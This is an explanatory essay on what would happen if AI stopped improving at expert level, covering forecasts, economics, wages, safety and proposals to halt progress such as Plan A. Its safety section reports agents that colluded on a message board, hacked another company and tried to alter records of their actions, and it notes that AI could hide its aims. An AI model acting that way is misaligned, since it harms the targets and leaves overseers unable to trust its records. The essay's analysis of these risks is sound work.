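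| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | Each respondent's own | 50% by 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Each respondent's own | Median 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it happens before 2100 |
| *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* | Month-long software tasks, 50% success | The past trend continues | Late 2029 |
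| Whitfill and colleagues | Month-long software tasks, 50% success | None, and growth in computing power slows | 2033 |
| Chan and colleagues | AI automates months-long AI research projects | Recent trends continue | Mid-2028 |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Size of the explosion after AI automates AI research | Software only | About 60% for more than 3 years of progress in under 1, about 20% for more than 10 |
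| Kokotajlo, before the METR report, in Sözcü | AI smarter, faster and cheaper than people in every field | Strong | About 50% by 2029 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | AI already makes progress 1.7 times as fast | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Strong, and extends beyond AI research | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
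| thezvi | Superhuman AI Researcher | Strong, but uncertain | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |

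## What would follow if AI stopped at expert level?

If AI stopped improving once it matched skilled professionals, it would still transform the economy, because companies could run millions of copies of it. How long it stayed at that level would depend on what had stopped it.

### A ceiling, a price or a ban

AI could reach a technical ceiling, where nobody knows how to build anything better. Physics gives little reason to expect a permanent ceiling just above the best people. A limit in the training method is more likely. For example, models might learn all they can from human work in fields where no machine can check the answers. Such a ceiling would last until someone found a better method. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo argues that every barrier people have named for deep learning, the training of large neural networks, has been overcome within a couple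 of years. He overstates this, since models still can't learn continually on the job. But the record is a good reason not to treat one or two years without progress as proof of a ceiling.

AI could also stop because better systems would cost more than they were worth. Second Thoughts suggests that computers' lead over people seems to shrink as tasks get more open-ended, perhaps because the number of possibilities grows so quickly. If so, each step beyond a talented person would cost far more than the last. The essay dates from the time of GPT-4, and AI's later successes in research mathematics count against the pattern, though proofs are unusually easy to check.

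Customers might not want to pay for more intelligence, because bottlenecks such as slow drug trials would limit what they gained from it. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones calls this gain the "marginal returns to intelligence".

An economic limit on AI would last only as long as better models cost too much to develop. Suppose the next model would cost $300 billion to develop but earn only $30 billion. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, the cost would fall to $30 billion in about two years. If efficiency improved by only 10% a year, that would take about 24 years. Slower growth in computing power would lengthen the wait.

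The last possibility is that people could build better AI but agree not to. This is the least stable of the three, because anyone who broke the agreement could quickly gain a great deal. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the AI Futures Project's assumption that, without restrictions, AI would take two months to go from matching top experts in virtually every field to superintelligence.

| What stops AI | What keeps it at expert level | What could end the plateau |
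|---|---|---|
| Technical ceiling | Nobody knows a better method | A new method, or a new source of training data |
| Economic limit | Better AI costs more than it earns | Cheaper chips, more efficient algorithms, or a buyer such as an army that cares less about cost |
| Deliberate halt | Laws, treaties and inspections | Cheating, a change of government, or a decision that it is safe to continue |

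Test scores would level off whether the limit were technical or economic. A company could find out which it was by spending ten times as much on one model. The model would improve somewhat if the limit were economic, but not at all if it were technical.

Official planners have considered slower progress, but not the specific case of AI stopping at expert level. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), an OECD working paper that doesn't represent the organisation's official view, sets out four scenarios, from stalled to accelerated progress. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* has five, grouped by whether progress slows, continues or takes off. These scenarios describe what happens by a certain date, so a stall could leave AI well below expert level in many fields. CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures* treats the pace of progress and the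 concentration of control as separate questions, which is helpful because a plateau could leave one company in charge or hundreds of companies with similar AI.

### How many expert-level workers?

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated in October 2025 that the company's chips could do the work of about 7 million people, on tasks that AI could already do. The calculation starts from the roughly 19 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) that OpenAI's models produced each day. Epoch AI then converted tokens into working days in two ways:

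- A person thinks at about 380 words a minute, or some 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers.
- On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour. That is 0.8 to 8 million tokens for a full day, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers.

The figure of 7 million combines the two methods, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Chan and colleagues followed the second method for their estimate of millions of top researchers, using data from AI research tasks. They divided 10 trillion tokens a day by 500,000 tokens per researcher-day to get 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million. Their result isn't independent confirmation, because they borrowed Epoch AI's approach.

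If expert-level AI needed 100 times as many tokens per task as the systems behind these estimates, the estimate of 7 million workers would fall to 70,000. That could well be true of the hardest work, since GPT-6 Astra's solutions to Erdős problems cost up to $1,384 each.

However, running costs are falling quickly. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of performance on tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If the cost of expert-level work fell at the same rate, the money that paid for 7 million AI workers would pay for about 90 million a year later and more than a billion after two years. A limit on quality would not by itself stop AI from getting cheaper, though the fall might slow, because developers often train cheap models on the answers of better ones.

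Copies also have advantages unrelated to intelligence. Second Thoughts points out that human teams often have to wait for the one person who understands some part of a project. If that worker were an AI, the company could copy it, along with all its memories of the project.

### A thousand times as many researchers

Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers, so 7 million digital ones would be roughly a thousandfold increase. They would not make research a thousand times faster, because many would duplicate each other's work. If the pace of research grows with the square root of the number of researchers, a thousandfold workforce makes research about 32 times as fast. The exponent λ from the equation for the growth of ideas measures this crowding:

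| λ | Pace with 1,000 times the researchers | Pace with 1,000,000 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no crowding) | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
| 0.5 (square root) | 32 times | 1,000 times |
| 0.3 | 8 times | 63 times |

Even at 8 times the pace, researchers would make a decade of progress in 15 months. However, nobody has measured λ for a workforce this large, and the formula must fail at some point. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. Yet the usual formula implies that a large enough team could.

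Trammell therefore adds a second limit, the technology for dividing up research, coordinating it and combining the results. Suppose a company's workforce grows 1,000-fold, but its tools can usefully coordinate only 100 times its present workforce. Under the square-root rule, research then goes 10 times as fast, and the other 90% of the workforce adds nothing until the tools improve. If the tools improve as quickly as the workforce grows, they don't hold research back. If they improve only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may speed up research but won't make it keep accelerating.

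New copies of an AI can start with everything their colleagues know, so replacing human researchers with AIs could cause a large one-time increase in how many researchers can usefully work together. But copies also share the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Drug trials and other slow experiments would still slow progress, and the 32-fold figure does not include those delays. The figure applies best to fields where researchers can do nearly everything on a computer.

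AI research is largely such a field, which makes an economic plateau less stable. At 32 times the pace, the 24 years of waiting in the earlier example would shrink to nine months, unless a shortage of chips slowed experiments or ideas became much harder to find. AI might therefore stay at expert level for long only if a technical limit were very hard to overcome, or if people stopped it from working on its successors.

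### Wages and employment

Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 could debug a program for $1 to $10, while an engineer would need an hour and earn $50 to $100 for the same work. If AI could do every task in a job at such prices, few employers would pay a person much more than they would pay for the AI.

But 7 million digital workers could not replace all of the world's office workers. Employers would compete for them, and the price of AI work would rise towards the human wage. Chip owners would collect most of the gain at first, and wages would fall mainly as the supply of AI grew. With costs falling 13-fold a year, that supply might grow quickly.

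What happens to wages depends on whether displaced workers have other tasks to move into. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh model an economy in which tasks vary in complexity and machines take over the simplest first. Automation lowers wages by crowding workers into the remaining tasks, while investment in machines and buildings raises wages by making people more productive at those tasks. Wages can rise forever if there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, but they collapse if machines eventually do everything that people can do. They can also fall before then if automation moves faster than investment.

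A lasting plateau at expert level falls between these outcomes. AI would do most intellectual work, but people would keep much of the physical work and the jobs for which others insist on a human. Electricians might earn more in a richer economy, though former accountants would retrain and compete with them. Cheap, capable robots would take over much of this remaining work.

Average pay equals labour's share of income times output per worker, so if automation cuts labour's share, output per worker has to rise to keep average pay from falling. If the share fell from 60% to 20%, output per worker would have to triple. That would take 37 years at 3% growth a year, about four years at 30%, and less than two years at 85%.

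The AI Futures Project expects growth at the top of that range. In its scenario of a deliberate halt, which Rodriguez and Cox describe, the economy grows by about 85% a year in the early 2030s, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs. A "citizens' dividend" paid from AI profits replaces lost wages. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review, puts the dividend at $45,000 in 2032. It describes the growth forecast as too high and gives a guess of 30% to 60% a year. Even growth in this lower range would be several times faster than any large economy has sustained.

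Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic effects of AI to spread over decades. Their best example is the electric motor. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with one large motor, and they took about 40 years to redesign their buildings and working methods around many small ones. A hospital or a law firm might need to reorganise just as thoroughly to get much out of AI.

Current evidence partly supports both views. According to Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026), OpenAI found that workers in the jobs most vulnerable to automation use AI for three times as many of their relevant tasks as other workers, but even they use it for only a fraction of what it could do. This gap between what AI can do and what workers use it for supports Narayanan and Kapoor, though OpenAI has an interest in reassuring people about jobs.

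Young workers may already be losing out to AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used American payroll records and found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations, while employment of older workers had held up. The researchers accounted for how individual companies were faring, but other causes, such as the end of a hiring boom in technology, are hard to rule out completely. If AI is the cause, it may have replaced the textbook knowledge of beginners before it could replace experience. Expert-level AI would threaten experienced workers too.

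A plateau might even speed up adoption, because companies would no longer have a reason to wait for next year's model before reorganising. Slow adoption would only delay the effects. Losing jobs over forty years rather than five would be much easier on accountants, since most could retire before the change was complete, but the pace would have less effect on how much accounting people eventually do.

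### Would the world be safer?

People could understand and check the work of expert-level AI much more easily than that of a superintelligence. Laws and safety tests would not go out of date every few months. Safety researchers could study AI whose abilities were no longer advancing, and AI could help them with alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals people intend. Kokotajlo thinks a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each working at 100 times human speed, could plausibly solve alignment in a few years. He doubts that people alone could do it in a decade.

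But somebody first has to know that those researchers are trustworthy. Kokotajlo warns that a clever enough system could hide its real aims until it no longer had to. A system wouldn't need to be superintelligent to do this, since human spies and fraudsters sometimes deceive experts for years.

People would also run short of time to check the AI's work. If one person can check ten days of AI work in a day, checking the work of 7 million digital workers would take 700,000 full-time reviewers.

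The 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked into another company, Hugging Face, shows how much the number of agents can matter, even when none is superintelligent. About 1,200 agents were each supposed to complete cybersecurity tests alone, but Chan and colleagues report that they coordinated on a makeshift message board and tried to alter the records of what they had done. Loss of control would therefore be a danger even if AI got no cleverer. People did discover what these agents had done, though, whereas a group of superintelligent systems might have left no trace.

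Misuse could get worse during a plateau, because expert-level AI would become cheaper and more widely available. A person who wanted to make a biological weapon could get tireless expert help with virology. Defenders would have the same help, but Chan and colleagues point out that a virus spreads by itself, while someone has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person. In computer security, attackers and defenders would be more evenly matched.

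Expert-level AI could also make it easier to seize power. A would-be dictator has always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and police, and some of them refuse. Obedient AI systems that could do enough of their work would remove that check, even if the systems were no smarter than the people they replaced. A plateau would help a little if it gave rival companies and countries time to catch up, since it is harder to dominate others who have equally good AI.

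Fast research brings dangers too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers what would happen if AI drove a century of technological progress in a few years, with risks that include new weapons of mass destruction and AI-enabled autocracies. At 32 times the normal pace, a century of research takes about three years. Expert-level AI could therefore cause many of the problems people associate with superintelligence, at least in fields that don't depend on slow experiments.

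A plateau still seems safer than a rapid rise to superintelligence because people would have more time to notice and correct mistakes, though how much safer depends on whether they use that time.

### Proposals to stop on purpose

The Future of Life Institute's proposed ban on superintelligence would allow expert-level AI, but its 2025 statement includes no plan for how governments would enforce it. Inspectors would need a measurable threshold, such as a limit on the computing power used in a training run, because nobody can inspect a data centre for AI that "significantly" outperforms all humans.

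In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre wants to prevent any system from combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence at the level of the best people. AI with only one or two of these could remain a tool. For example, AlphaFold is extremely good at one job but does little else, and a general chatbot can be very useful while people direct each step. Aguirre would limit computing power and hold developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three.

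Aguirre's line would probably forbid some of what this section has described. A million AI workers who could run long projects alone, at the level of top experts in every field, would have all three properties. His tools have the same weakness as Drexler's bounded services. A program that keeps assigning them new tasks makes them autonomous, and customers will often want that.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 and also known as Plan A, would let AI advance further before stopping. It is a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow down, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. AI still improves until about 2035, when it matches top human experts at almost all tasks. The countries then hold it near that level while they work on alignment. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks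 people can delay superintelligence but can't prevent it.

Under the plan, countries first declare their data centres and pause the training of new models. Training later resumes under what the group calls "Total Research Transparency". Companies publish their algorithms and let others examine their models, but don't release the models for anyone to run. This makes dangerous research easier to spot. It also weakens the incentive to race, because a company that found a better algorithm would have to share it.

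Kokotajlo argues that inspectors could verify such a deal, because about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. He estimates that the monitoring hardware would initially cost less than $10 billion, then add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

The missing 1% of chips might matter if the halt lasted long enough. If algorithmic efficiency kept tripling every year, a secret project with 1% of today's chips could, after a little over four years, match what the entire supply can do today. The deal therefore has to slow down research on algorithms as well as count chips, but researchers can work on some algorithms with a small computer and no permission. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* also raises the concern that the group's case against secret projects rests on uncertain guesses about how much computing power such projects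 would need.

A reader quoted in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* makes a related objection. He expects millions of AI systems at the level of top experts to lead to superintelligence within a few years, even under the plan. Another reader replies that the deal would strictly regulate AI research on legal chips. That reply holds only if inspectors can distinguish research on better AI from the systems' other work.

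Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* raises what may be the most serious problem. The plan pauses software just short of an intelligence explosion but lets countries keep building data centres. If the deal then collapsed, the explosion would have far more computing power behind it than if nobody had paused. The AI Futures Project's answer is to have the new chips destroyed if the deal fails. China would build its new data centres in Canada, and the United States would build its own in Mongolia. If the deal failed, each could expect its rival to seize its data centres, so it would destroy its chips first. This might work, but it requires two governments to place very valuable property within a rival's reach and to destroy it in time during a crisis.

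The group also considers a nearly complete pause, which it calls Plan S. The pause would avoid building up AI that later escapes control, but it would give up most of the economic gains and AI's help with safety research. The group expects even a well-run version to collapse within a decade or so, which is largely why it prefers Plan A. Someone who trusted governments to keep a treaty for fifty years could reasonably choose Plan S.

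Competition makes either plan unlikely. Leading companies would lose their advantage over rivals, and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. Kokotajlo and his co-authors put the chance of Plan A or something similar at 5% to 20%. Kokotajlo thinks that even if it happened, there would be about a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

Any halt also delays the benefits of better AI. Chan and colleagues say that an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures forward by years or decades, and people would die waiting for them. But by stopping at expert level, we would lose only what superintelligence would add to the work of millions of expert researchers. That might be rather little where patients have to wait for a five-year trial, but it could be a great deal where progress needs an idea that no expert would ever have.
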